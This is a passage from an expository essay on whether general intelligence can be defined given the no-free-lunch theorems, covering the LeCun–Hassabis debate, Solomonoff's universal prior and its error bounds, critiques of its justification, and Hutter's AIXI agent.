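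Majumdar concludes only that the term "general intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the problems and their weights, not that general intelligence is impossible. This conclusion is weaker than step 4 and easier to defend. Legg and Hutter specify the weights in their measure, so it meets Majumdar's requirement.

Some of the paper's theorems prove less than Majumdar claims. One shows that, across all distributions over a finite set of tasks, an agent's lowest expected score is its score on its worst task. Majumdar infers that no definition of AGI can use the same pass mark for every distribution. But an agent that scores at least 0.9 on every task will average at least 0.9 under any distribution. Such an agent is impossible only when tasks conflict, as in the two versions of the game with twenty notes.

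Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make an agent fail the axioms. Suppose the breadth axiom allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, and an agent currently has no chance of drawing a task it would fail. If we move 4 per cent of the probability to tasks it can't do, the agent still satisfies the axiom. Majumdar's proof needs a shift larger than the permitted failure rate, so a tiny change matters only to an agent already close to the limit.

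Majumdar also proves that no program can decide for every agent whether it satisfies the axioms. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs can determine about other programs. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever. If agents have to finish within a fixed time and the tasks are finite in number and length, an evaluator can run each agent on every task and calculate its score.

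### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea of general intelligence in a podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said (quoted in Sullivan, 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*). He argued that people can think only of problems they can grasp, so they never notice the ones they can't. He added that many mathematical arguments support this. As an example, he said that humans are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

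Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any practical, finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning. But he said a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models come close to this because they are approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

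Hassabis replaces step 1's requirement of a high average over all problems with the ability to learn any problem eventually. But a universal Turing machine can run any program without being able to find the right one from data. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet it learns nothing until someone installs a learning program, whose inductive bias then affects what the laptop can learn.

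Putnam's diagonal argument is also a problem for Hassabis. If a brain or an AI model is equivalent to a Turing machine running a particular program, then its predictions are computable. So there is a computable sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step, however much time, memory and data it has. The claim that one system could learn anything computable is therefore false if taken literally. The argument doesn't rule out the weaker claim that every computable task has a program that performs it, and that a universal machine could run that program if it had it.

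In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors published a longer version of his case, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which answers Hassabis directly. They take universal intelligence to be the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and they take Hassabis to mean by general intelligence the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say that humans have neither. They consider it far from obvious that human brains are even approximately universal machines, and argue that even if they are, limits on memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

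This fraction is tiny for any finite system. There are 1,048,576 possible pictures made of 20 black or white pixels, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 ways to sort them into two groups. A system with a million bits of memory has only 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible states. Even if each state sorted the pictures differently, the system could produce at most one in every 2 to the power 48,576 of the possible sortings.

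But this calculation counts every way of sorting equally, which repeats step 2. Almost all of these ways are as patternless as a million coin tosses. The calculation shows that finite systems miss nearly everything if all functions matter equally, but not that they miss much of what anyone wants to do.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use particular skills to show that humans are not the best at every task. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that beats him. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which humans can't do at a high level. The critics Sullivan mentions reply that someone can be a generalist without being the best at everything, especially compared with a calculator.

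### Finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues say that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out any definition that claims true generality, because no single algorithm works best on every problem. That premise does follow from the search theorem, which shows that all algorithms have the same average performance over all functions. An algorithm that did at least as well as another on every function and better on one would have a higher average. But Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require being best on every problem, which is the strictest meaning of "general".

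Goldfeder and colleagues then restate the point in terms of energy. An approach that spends finite energy on a finite set of tasks should outperform one that divides the same energy among infinitely many, because in the limit each of those tasks gets none. They conclude that no definition can feasibly cover everything computable and reject Legg and Hutter's for this reason.

The energy argument is separate, because the no-free-lunch theorems don't involve energy. They hold for algorithms with unlimited computing power and for as few as eight functions, when there would be plenty of energy for each. The energy argument depends on its own premise, that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others.

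Multiplication is a counterexample to that premise. A pupil who had to memorise every product separately could never finish, because there are infinitely many. But the method children learn at school takes a finite effort to master and works for any pair of numbers. After that, the pupil only spends effort on the multiplications that come up. Very long numbers will still exhaust any fixed supply of time and paper, but that limit comes from the size of a problem, not from there being infinitely many problems.

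The premise would be more plausible if all functions were equally likely, because then a learner could not use what it discovers about one input to predict anything about another. How much tasks have in common in our world is an empirical matter. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training a system on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure. They also note that it can hurt when tasks compete for the system's capacity or pull its training in conflicting directions, which researchers call negative transfer.

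Even if no effort carried over from one task to another, the conclusion would depend on the weights. Suppose the first task has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The first ten tasks then have more than 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that can master each of these ten with a tenth of its energy can ignore the infinitely many others and still score above 0.999. The energy argument works only if tasks far down the list continue to matter, and weights that sum to 1 prevent this.

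Goldfeder and colleagues have better evidence for a more modest claim, that specialising often helps. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed and trained it for that task. They also cite proofs that planning problems can become intractable in the worst case, so a planner that handles only a restricted set of situations may avoid computations that a fully general one can't. They point out that in ecology, a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on arguments of this kind, disputes the step from biology to AI, arguing that the trade-offs constraining human cognition need not constrain artificial systems.

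Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. They expect an AI that does both to be worse at protein folding than a specialist, but they make an exception for a system that contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. This exception is large because only an agent's behaviour matters in Legg and Hutter's framework. A collection of specialists with a good way of choosing between them therefore counts as a single agent, and it may be a very general one.

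In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. But measuring speed does not by itself avoid the theorems, because all algorithms would tie on speed too if all possible tasks counted equally. The proposal avoids the theorems because it covers only tasks that humans can do or that are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues leave it to others to define usefulness.

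### Ways out of the argument

Avoiding the conclusion that nothing is generally intelligent requires rejecting step 1 or step 2. The most direct way is to change the weights. Hutter's programme gives simple environments more weight than complex ones, so its defenders have to explain why simplicity should count for so much.

Another way is to drop the average and require an agent to learn eventually in every environment of some class. This is close to what Hassabis has in mind, but Putnam's argument shows that no computable agent can do this for the class of all computable environments. Traps are a further obstacle, since an agent may not survive long enough to learn.

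One can also restrict the problems, as Goldfeder and colleagues do. Chollet did so in 2019 with a measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills over a given range of tasks. The resulting definition is only as general as the range its author chooses.

Finally, one can compare an agent only with others that have the same time and memory. This sets a standard that real systems could meet, which answers the complaint that universal definitions are not feasible. It does not answer the four-step argument, because agents with equal resources still tie if all problems count equally.

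## Weighting problems by simplicity

Hutter's programme replaces the no-free-lunch argument's equal weighting of problems with Solomonoff's universal prior. This prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight and halves that weight for each extra bit of program length. Under it, some algorithms do better than others, but how much better depends on the kind of problem.

### A machine fed with coin tosses

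The definition uses a monotone machine, which is a Turing machine that reads its input from left to right and writes its output from left to right without ever erasing anything. Take a universal machine of this kind as the reference machine U, and toss a fair coin to decide each bit of its input. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with the string x. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, gives the formula

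M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p).

The sum covers every input p that makes U write x, possibly followed by more bits, unless a shorter beginning of p already does so. Shorter inputs count for more because the tosses produce any particular n-bit input with probability 1/2^n.

A toy machine shows why choosing programs by coin toss amounts to having a prior over hypotheses. The machine first reads two bits. If both are 0, it writes 1s forever; otherwise, it copies the rest of its input to its output. When the input comes from coin tosses, the machine writes endless 1s with probability 1/4 and random bits with probability 3/4. Its output therefore has the same distribution as a Bayesian mixture ξ of two hypotheses, "always 1" with a prior of 1/4 and "fair coin" with a prior of 3/4.

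Suppose the output begins with ten 1s. The probability of this is 1 under "always 1" and 1/1,024 under "fair coin", so Bayes' rule raises the weight of "always 1" to

(1/4) / (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.997.

The mixture's probability that the next bit is a 1 has risen from 5/8 to about 0.9985. If a 0 ever appears, the weight of "always 1" drops to zero and the mixture gives 0 and 1 equal probability from then on.

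A universal machine does the same with every computable hypothesis at once. The first part of the input selects a program, and later tosses supply any randomness the program needs. The machine can write x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1), the probabilities of x followed by a 0 or a 1, may add to less than M(x). Solomonoff rescaled these probabilities to correct for this.

### Solomonoff's bound

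The most useful property of the universal prior is dominance. In sequence prediction, the environment is simply a source of bits, because the predictions don't affect what comes next. A mixture ξ adds up one term for each source in its hypothesis class, and no term is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every string x,

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the source μ. In the toy example, the mixture gives ten 1s a probability of about 0.2507, of which "always 1" alone contributes 0.25. For the universal prior, w(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)), ignoring a constant factor that depends on the machine.

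Solomonoff used dominance in 1978 to show how quickly the predictor learns. Let ξₜ be the probability that the mixture gives to a 1 at step t, and let μₜ be the true probability. If the data come from a computable source μ, then

E[(ξ₁ − μ₁)² + (ξ₂ − μ₂)² + (ξ₃ − μ₃)² + …] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where E is the average over the sequences that μ can produce. The proof has three steps:

1. By dominance, μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 2^K(μ) for every string x, so its natural logarithm is at most K(μ) · ln 2. The average of this logarithm, called the relative entropy, has the same limit.
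2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the relative entropy splits into one term per bit.
3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality shows that the expected term for bit t is at least 2(ξₜ − μₜ)². Twice the total expected squared error is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2.

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the same chain of inequalities for any mixture, with ln(1/w(μ)) in place of K(μ) · ln 2. In the toy example, if the true source is "always 1", which has weight 1/4, the squared errors add up to at most (ln 4)/2, or about 0.69. The actual errors are 0.375 at the first step, 0.3 at the second, 0.214 at the third and so on, and their squares add up to about 0.30.

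For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total squared error over an endless sequence is at most about 347. On average, the predictor is therefore wrong by more than 0.1 fewer than 35,000 times, and its errors shrink to zero with probability 1. If the source is deterministic, the predictor can favour the wrong bit at most about 1,000 times, because each such mistake at least halves the probability that ξ gives to the whole sequence, which dominance keeps above 1/2^1000.

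*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) calls the assumption that data come from a computable source very weak. The source can even be a fair coin, since a short program can describe the rule "each bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2". All predictors tie under this distribution in the no-free-lunch theorem. Solomonoff's mixture includes it as one hypothesis among many, so a predictor that uses the mixture can learn that its data are noise.

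The bound applies to each computable source separately, without averaging over problems, but it is weak when K(μ) is large. If someone writes down a million coin tosses and a predictor must predict that exact list, K is about a million and the bound allows a mistake at every bit. Nearly all strings of a million bits are like this, so the bound is consistent with predictors tying when all problems have equal weight.

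### The free lunch in classification

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter holds that all induction problems, including classification, are forms of sequence prediction. But the classifiers in Wolpert's theorem get no feedback after training. Solomonoff's bound limits how many errors a predictor makes, but not when it makes them, so they could all fall on the unseen inputs. Lattimore and Hutter therefore proved separate results for classification.

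Lattimore and Hutter's first theorem concerns problems with two labels, where the inputs are all the strings of n bits and a fixed number of them are unseen. If the labels follow the universal prior and n is large enough, some algorithm has an expected error below 1/2. They call this result "extremely weak".

The algorithm in their proof hardly learns anything. If every training label is 1, it guesses 1 for the unseen inputs. For any other training data it uses one fixed label, whichever gives the lower expected error, so it does at least as well as blind guessing. Its advantage comes from the function that labels every input 1. A short program computes this function, so the function's probability stays above a positive number δ however large n is, while the other functions that fit the same training data become less and less probable. If δ were 1/1,000, the proof would guarantee an expected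 error of about 0.4995. Better algorithms may exist, but this theorem doesn't show how much better they could do.

Lattimore and Hutter's stronger theorem is about an algorithm that chooses the simplest function consistent with the training data. They measure a function's complexity roughly by the length of the shortest program that produces its labels when given the inputs. "The label is the last bit of the input" is therefore simple even if the list of inputs is complicated. When the training set is a small part of a large set of inputs that is easy to describe, the algorithm's error on the rest is at most about

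2 × (complexity of the true function) / (number of training examples).

If the true function has a complexity of 1,000 bits, training on 100,000 examples would give an error of at most about 2 per cent. This figure ignores some constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 for a natural reference machine. The theorem applies to every true function rather than to an average over functions, but it guarantees a low error only when the function is simple relative to the amount of data.

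The theorem also requires well-spread training data. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits and the label is the first bit. If the training data are the eight strings that begin with 0, every training label is 0. The simplest consistent function is then probably "always 0", which mislabels all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which strings to use for training, the algorithm will very likely find the right rule. With only sixteen inputs, the result could depend on the reference machine, but they expect this problem to disappear with more than a thousand.

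In the proof, random selection helps because a typical series of coin tosses has no short description. The algorithm's function agrees with the true function on all the training inputs, so any input on which they differ must be unseen. If both functions are simple and they differ in many places, two short programs are enough to work out the outcomes of many of the tosses that selected the training data. A typical series of tosses doesn't allow this, so the functions can't differ in many places.

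### Simple functions that are hard to search

The universal prior helps less in search problems. Streeter showed in 2003 that it allows a free lunch under some highly technical conditions. Everitt and colleagues replaced these with the simple condition that the search space is large enough. The required size depends on the reference machine.

Their proof compares two functions, each with a single needle. One has its needle at the first position, which a program of fixed length can specify however many positions there are. The other has its needle at a position with no short description. Among a million positions, at least one needs about 19 bits. In a large enough space, the second function is therefore more complex than the first, and so less probable, although the two have the same histogram. This means the prior isn't block uniform, so some algorithm has an advantage on some performance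 measure. In a separate proof, Everitt and colleagues show that there is also a free lunch when performance is measured by the number of probes needed to find the maximum.

However, they also prove that the expected number of probes grows in proportion to the size of the space, whatever algorithm the searcher uses. This is because needle-in-a-haystack functions are simple but hard to search. A program can describe one by specifying that there is a single needle and where it is. For a million places, this takes about 20 bits plus a constant, whereas a patternless function with two values takes about a million bits.

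Under the universal prior, each needle function in a space of |X| places has a probability of at least c/|X| for some constant c. There are |X| such functions, so together they have a probability of at least c however large the space is. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every search takes (|X| + 1)/2 probes on average. The expected number of probes under the prior is therefore at least c(|X| + 1)/2. If c were 1/1,000, this bound would be about 500 probes for a million places and 500,000 for a billion.

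Needle functions are easy to predict, since guessing 0 everywhere produces only one mistake, but a searcher has to find that one exception. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a function's complexity alone does not measure how hard it is to optimise. Dominance guarantees that a predictor will learn, but it also guarantees that hard search problems keep a fixed share of the probability.

A similar argument, which doesn't use needles, applies to computable algorithms. A program can simulate the algorithm on every possible function and output one on which it does as badly as possible. This program is at most a constant longer than the algorithm, so every short algorithm has a simple function on which it finds the maximum only at the last probe. The universal prior gives that function a weight that doesn't shrink as the space grows.

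The constants in these results may be extremely small. Everitt and colleagues estimate a constant of around 2^−100 for an algorithm with a 100-bit description. With that constant, the lower limit on expected search time would not exceed a single probe until the space had more than 10^30 places. Expected search times can also differ greatly between algorithms, even though they all grow in proportion to the space. So the theorems rule out a search time that grows more slowly than the space, but they allow some algorithms a large advantage in spaces of realistic size.

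### What incomputability costs

Putnam defeated a predictor by running it and reversing its guesses. A program can't do this to Solomonoff's predictor, because no program computes it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes Putnam's result as a conflict between requiring a predictor to learn every computable pattern and requiring it to be computable. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern, so it can't be computable.

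A program can still approximate M(x) from below. It runs all possible inputs in parallel and adds an input's weight to the total whenever that input produces x. The total never falls and it approaches M(x), but the program can't compute the remaining gap. A prediction is harder to approximate because it is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), which can move up or down as the estimates of both terms rise.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the predictions from below. Suppose one could. Another program could then write 1s until the approximation shows that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The predictor eventually learns any computable sequence, so each run of 1s must end. But the whole sequence is also computable, and the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 at every 0, so it never learns the sequence,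 which is a contradiction.

Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that every approximation loses what made Solomonoff's predictor attractive, the guarantee that it learns every computable pattern.

Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes two unsatisfactory options for defenders of Solomonoff prediction. They can recommend computable approximations, but different approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. Or they can insist on the incomputable original, which cannot guide the inferences of humans or machines.

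An approximation can keep part of the guarantee. A mixture of a million computable sources is computable, and it still dominates each of them. Solomonoff's bound, with ln(1/w(μ)) in place of K(μ) · ln 2, therefore holds for each source in the mixture. The guarantee no longer covers sources outside the list. Sterkenburg thinks that advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to examine the inductive bias of their methods.

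### The case for simplicity

Everitt and colleagues defend the universal prior by giving equal weight to programs rather than functions, which they consider more natural if an unknown program generated the function. With a million inputs and two labels, for example, this makes "always 0" far more probable than any patternless function, because many more programs compute it. Equal weights on functions would make them equally probable.

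Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses this idea to derive Ockham's razor. He assumes that we live in a multiverse containing every computable universe and that, before we observe anything, each program of up to L bits is equally likely to be the one that generates our universe. He then lets L grow without limit.

Suppose the shortest program that fits our observations so far has l bits. We can make other programs for the same universe by appending bits that the machine never reads. About 2^(L − l) programs of this kind have at most L bits, and by a theorem of algorithmic information theory, the total number of consistent programs up to that length is not much larger. The same count applies to each possible future. If the shortest program for the past and one future has 100 bits, and the shortest for the past and another future has 110 bits, the first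 future has about 2^10, or 1,024, times as many programs, so it is about 1,024 times as probable.

Hutter points out that his starting assumption, if anything, favours long programs over short ones, because most programs of up to L bits have nearly L bits. He also shows that the result holds with unequal weights, as long as the probability of a program length falls more slowly than exponentially as the length increases.

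He is dismissive of the no-free-lunch theorems. He says that a uniform average is almost entirely about white noise, and that nobody cares about the maximum of a white-noise function. He argues that the theorems don't apply if the world has any effective structure, and that assuming such structure is as safe as assuming that classical logic is good for reasoning about the world.

But the derivation still depends on whether we count strings or programs. If we give equal weight to all strings of a given length, past observations don't help us predict the future, whereas giving equal weight to all programs makes the simplest continuation the most likely. Both choices are impartial, so preferring one requires a further reason. Hutter counts programs because he assumes that a randomly chosen program generates our universe, and someone who rejects this assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion.

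The argument also assumes that the process generating the data is as flexible as a universal machine. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines weaker devices, for which some simple outputs are improbable. Predictions with one such device, a finite-state transducer (a machine with fixed, limited memory), were only 63 per cent accurate. Simpler hypotheses are often still more probable in such cases, but the argument for preferring them is weaker.

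### Is the justification circular?

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that another justification of Ockham's razor, based on Solomonoff's bound, is circular. According to this justification, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because Solomonoff's predictor prefers simple continuations and the bound shows that it will learn the truth whenever the source is computable.

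Sterkenburg's argument relies on a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. He calls a source "effective" if a program can approximate its probabilities from below, as with M. The theorem shows that the predictors that result from feeding coin tosses to a universal machine are exactly the Bayesian mixtures of all effective sources, with any weights that are themselves effective. The apparent preference for simplicity is therefore equivalent to an assumption that the source is effective. Sterkenburg concludes that the bound shows only that predictors which assume an effective source do well when the source is effective.

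The proof of Solomonoff's bound supports this charge, since it uses dominance but not simplicity. In the toy example, raising the weight of "always 1" from 1/4 to 3/4 lowers its bound from 0.69 to 0.14, whichever hypothesis is simpler. Every Bayesian mixture has a bound of this kind for each source in its hypothesis class.

Even the connection with program length is not essential. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that one could use a biased coin instead of a fair one and still get the same class of predictors by changing the universal machine. With a biased coin, two inputs of equal length can have different probabilities, so probability no longer depends on length alone.

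A defender can reply that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Weights over an infinite list of hypotheses must eventually become small. For any computable set of weights w, there is also a constant C such that w(ν) is at most C · 2^(−K(ν)) for every hypothesis ν. So no computable prior can keep favouring complex hypotheses indefinitely. But C may be enormous, so a prior can still favour a great many complex hypotheses over simple ones. And because the bound holds for every computable prior, it gives no special support to Solomonoff's, and it doesn't show that the true hypothesis is simple.

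In 2016 Sterkenburg suggested a more promising defence, which applies the assumption of computability to predictors and not to the world. We have little reason to think that nature must be computable, but any method of prediction that we can design probably is. For each predictor p in a mixture and for every possible sequence, dominance gives

(total loss of the mixture) − (total loss of p) ≤ log₂(1/w(p)).

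The loss here is logarithmic, so a prediction that gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and one that gives it 1/4 has a loss of two. If p has a weight of 1/2^1000, the mixture's total loss will exceed p's by at most 1,000 bits, even on a sequence that no program could generate. The mixture therefore does well whenever any predictor in the class does, whatever the source of the data.

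Sterkenburg now thinks that this defence fails too. If every possible method of prediction is computable, a mixture of all of them is not a possible method, because the mixture is incomputable. Allowing methods that a program can only approximate doesn't help, since versions of the diagonal argument apply to them too. In his 2026 chapter, he concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction.

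*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a 2025 paper in which Sterkenburg defends a different version of Ockham's razor, one based on statistical learning theory that does not assume the truth is simple. If a learner chooses from a class of rules with a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples it will probably do almost as well as the best rule in the class, whatever the source of the data. "Simple" here means that the class has limited variety, not that any one rule is short. If every rule in the class is bad, the learner will choose a bad rule despite this guarantee.

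## AIXI, the agent that plans with the universal prior

Hutter's agent AIXI extends Solomonoff's universal prior from prediction to choosing actions. This is a harder problem because an agent's actions affect what happens next, as a chess player's moves do, while the guesses of Solomonoff's predictor don't. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), the symbol for the mixture that the agent uses in place of the unknown true environment.

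### How AIXI chooses an action

Suppose first that an agent knows the true environment μ and will live for m steps. It can plan backwards. For the last step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward after each possible history. For the step before, it weights the percepts that could follow each action (a percept is an observation together with its reward) by their probabilities under μ, assuming that it will make the best final choice whichever percept arrives. It continues like this back to the present. The calculation alternates between taking a maximum over the agent's actions and an average over the percepts the environment might return. With two actions and two possible percepts, planning ten steps ahead involves about a million futures.

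In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter replaces μ with a version of the universal prior in which programs receive the agent's actions as input:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−length of q)

Here a₁…aₜ are the actions, e₁…eₜ are the percepts, and the sum covers every program q that returns those percepts when it receives those actions. As with Solomonoff's predictor, this amounts to a mixture of all computable environments, including random ones, with more weight on the simpler ones. Bayes' rule then updates the weight w(ν) of each environment ν:

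new weight of ν = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

If ν gave the percepts so far twice the probability that the mixture gave them, its weight has doubled.

AIXI plans with this mixture just as the informed agent plans with μ. At step k it takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

where "arg max" means the action that gives the maximum, and each r is the reward in the corresponding percept. The last sum covers the programs that reproduce both the actual history and the imagined future up to step m. The formula needs no separate term for learning, because a program that contradicts the history drops out of the sum. Dividing by the probability of the past would turn the remaining weights into probabilities, but it wouldn't change which action comes out best.

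The lifetime m has to be finite unless later rewards count for less. Hutter illustrates this with an agent that earns nothing while it works but can follow s days of uninterrupted work with s² days of holiday, earning a reward of 1 per day of holiday. If its lifetime is 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If its lifetime is infinite, it can always do better by working a little longer before its holiday, so it works forever and earns nothing.

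### An experiment that pays for itself

Suppose a diner can eat at a familiar café, where lunch is always worth 0.5, or at a new one. Lunch at the new café is always worth 1 in one possible environment and always worth 0 in the other. The diner gives the first environment a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.6.

If only one lunch remains, the familiar café is the better choice, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.4. With two lunches left, the answer changes:

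- **Familiar café first.** Both environments predict the same lunch there, so the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6. The familiar café is again the better choice, and the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
- **New café first.** With probability 0.4 the lunch is excellent, the diner goes back, and the total is 2. With probability 0.6 it is terrible, the diner returns to the familiar café, and the total is 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

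The new café is the better first choice only because the second choice can depend on the result of the first. A diner who had to choose both lunches in advance would do best to eat at the familiar café twice, since every fixed plan that includes the new one has an expected total of 0.9 or less. AIXI's formula allows for this dependence because it takes the maximum over the second action separately for each possible first percept.

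AIXI therefore explores without any special instruction. Genewein and colleagues contrast AIXI with learning methods that add a bonus for novelty. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and it stops once it is sure enough about its environment.

How much exploration is worthwhile depends on the prior. If the prior gives weight p to the new café being excellent, trying it first is worthwhile when more than 1/p − 1 lunches remain. Suppose the program for an excellent café is ten bits longer than the program for a terrible one. Then p is 1/1,025, and the diner should try the new café only if more than 1,024 lunches remain. Each further bit roughly doubles that number. A diner with fewer lunches left will never try the new café, even if it is excellent, and this is optimal under the prior.

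### Best on average, beaten in particular cases

AIXI is Bayes-optimal for the universal prior. It picks the actions that maximise the weighted average value, so no policy has a higher one. Hutter suggests that one can regard AIXI as optimal by construction, as many people regard the Bayesian solution to the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payout rates.

If another agent does better than AIXI in some environments, it must do worse in others. Suppose the weights sum to 1 and a specialist's value exceeds AIXI's by 0.5 in environments with a total weight of 0.001. The specialist must then lose at least 0.0005 of expected value in the other environments. But the prior may give very little weight to a task that matters to people. A game with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of about 2^−100, so AIXI could lose every time with almost no effect on its average.

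Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network with a standard training method, may beat AIXI on particular benchmarks. They point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained model must give AIXI the same training data. They say that AIXI must eventually outperform the specialised algorithm as the benchmarks broaden towards all computable tasks.

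This holds if the benchmarks are weighted by the universal prior. For example, if AIXI's overall lead over the specialist is 0.01, it must be ahead on any set of benchmarks with more than 99 per cent of the total weight, because the rest cannot account for the whole lead. There is no such guarantee for a thousand equally weighted tasks that people care about. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of usefulness in ours. One could restrict the hypothesis class, but they note that this would add strong assumptions.

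### Hutter's original claims

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that average. This property means little, because Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments.

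Hutter's other result concerns learning. A policy is *self-optimising* for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible in each of them as the agent's lifetime grows. Some classes have no such policy, because they contain traps like the one in the game with twenty notes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a simpler pair of environments, in which the first action sends the agent permanently to heaven (a reward of 1 at every step) or to hell (a reward of 0). The action that leads to heaven is different in each environment.

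Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too. The two cafés are a class for which such a policy exists. A diner with enough lunches left will try the new café, and a single bad lunch hardly affects a long-run average. Self-optimising policies also exist for slot-machine problems, repeated games, and prediction and classification tasks.

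The theorem applies only to an agent whose mixture is limited to a class of environments for which some policy is self-optimising. AIXI's mixture covers all computable environments, including the two with heaven and hell, and no policy is self-optimising for that class, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI. To get the guarantee, a designer has to restrict the class of environments in advance. Legg summarises the result as convergence to optimal behaviour in any setting where a general agent can achieve it, which leaves out the restriction on the agent's mixture.

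A version of Solomonoff's bound holds for AIXI's predictions, but only for the actions it takes. A diner who always eats at a familiar café predicts those lunches perfectly but may stay wrong about a new one forever. Accurate forecasts of what happens are enough for a predictor, but an agent also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently.

AIXI also lacks a useful limit on mistakes that depends only on the complexity of the environment, because a rewarding action can be simple to describe but hard to find. If only one of a million passwords earns a reward, an agent that learns only that its guess was wrong may fail 999,999 times. Hutter points out that no unbiased agent could do better. He also claims that AIXI is universally optimal, meaning that no program learns significantly faster, but he presents this as a conjecture, not a theorem.

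### The assumption of a computable world

Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI escapes the four-step argument because it does not weight all problems equally. It also assumes that the true environment is computable, which Hutter describes as its only assumption about the environment. Genewein and colleagues defend this assumption with the conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. They call the conjecture widely accepted but disputed by some, and mention Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no program can compute.

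Changing AIXI's goal does not change the reply to the no-free-lunch objection, because the agent still uses the universal mixture. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI maximise a continuous utility function of its whole history instead of a sum of rewards, and they prove that an optimal policy exists. They also have to interpret programs that stop producing percepts, either as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next.

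A more serious difficulty is that AIXI is incomputable. If a world contains a second AIXI, the first one's percepts depend on choices that no program can compute, so the true environment is outside the first agent's hypothesis class. The first agent may still do well in such a world, but the theorems no longer guarantee accurate predictions. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI also cannot consider itself part of its environment.

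Game theorists had already met this difficulty. An agent's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the policies that the other agents actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all the players in an infinitely repeated game have such priors and act Bayes-optimally, they come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing policy alone. The result requires a hypothesis class large enough to contain the players' own best responses to it.

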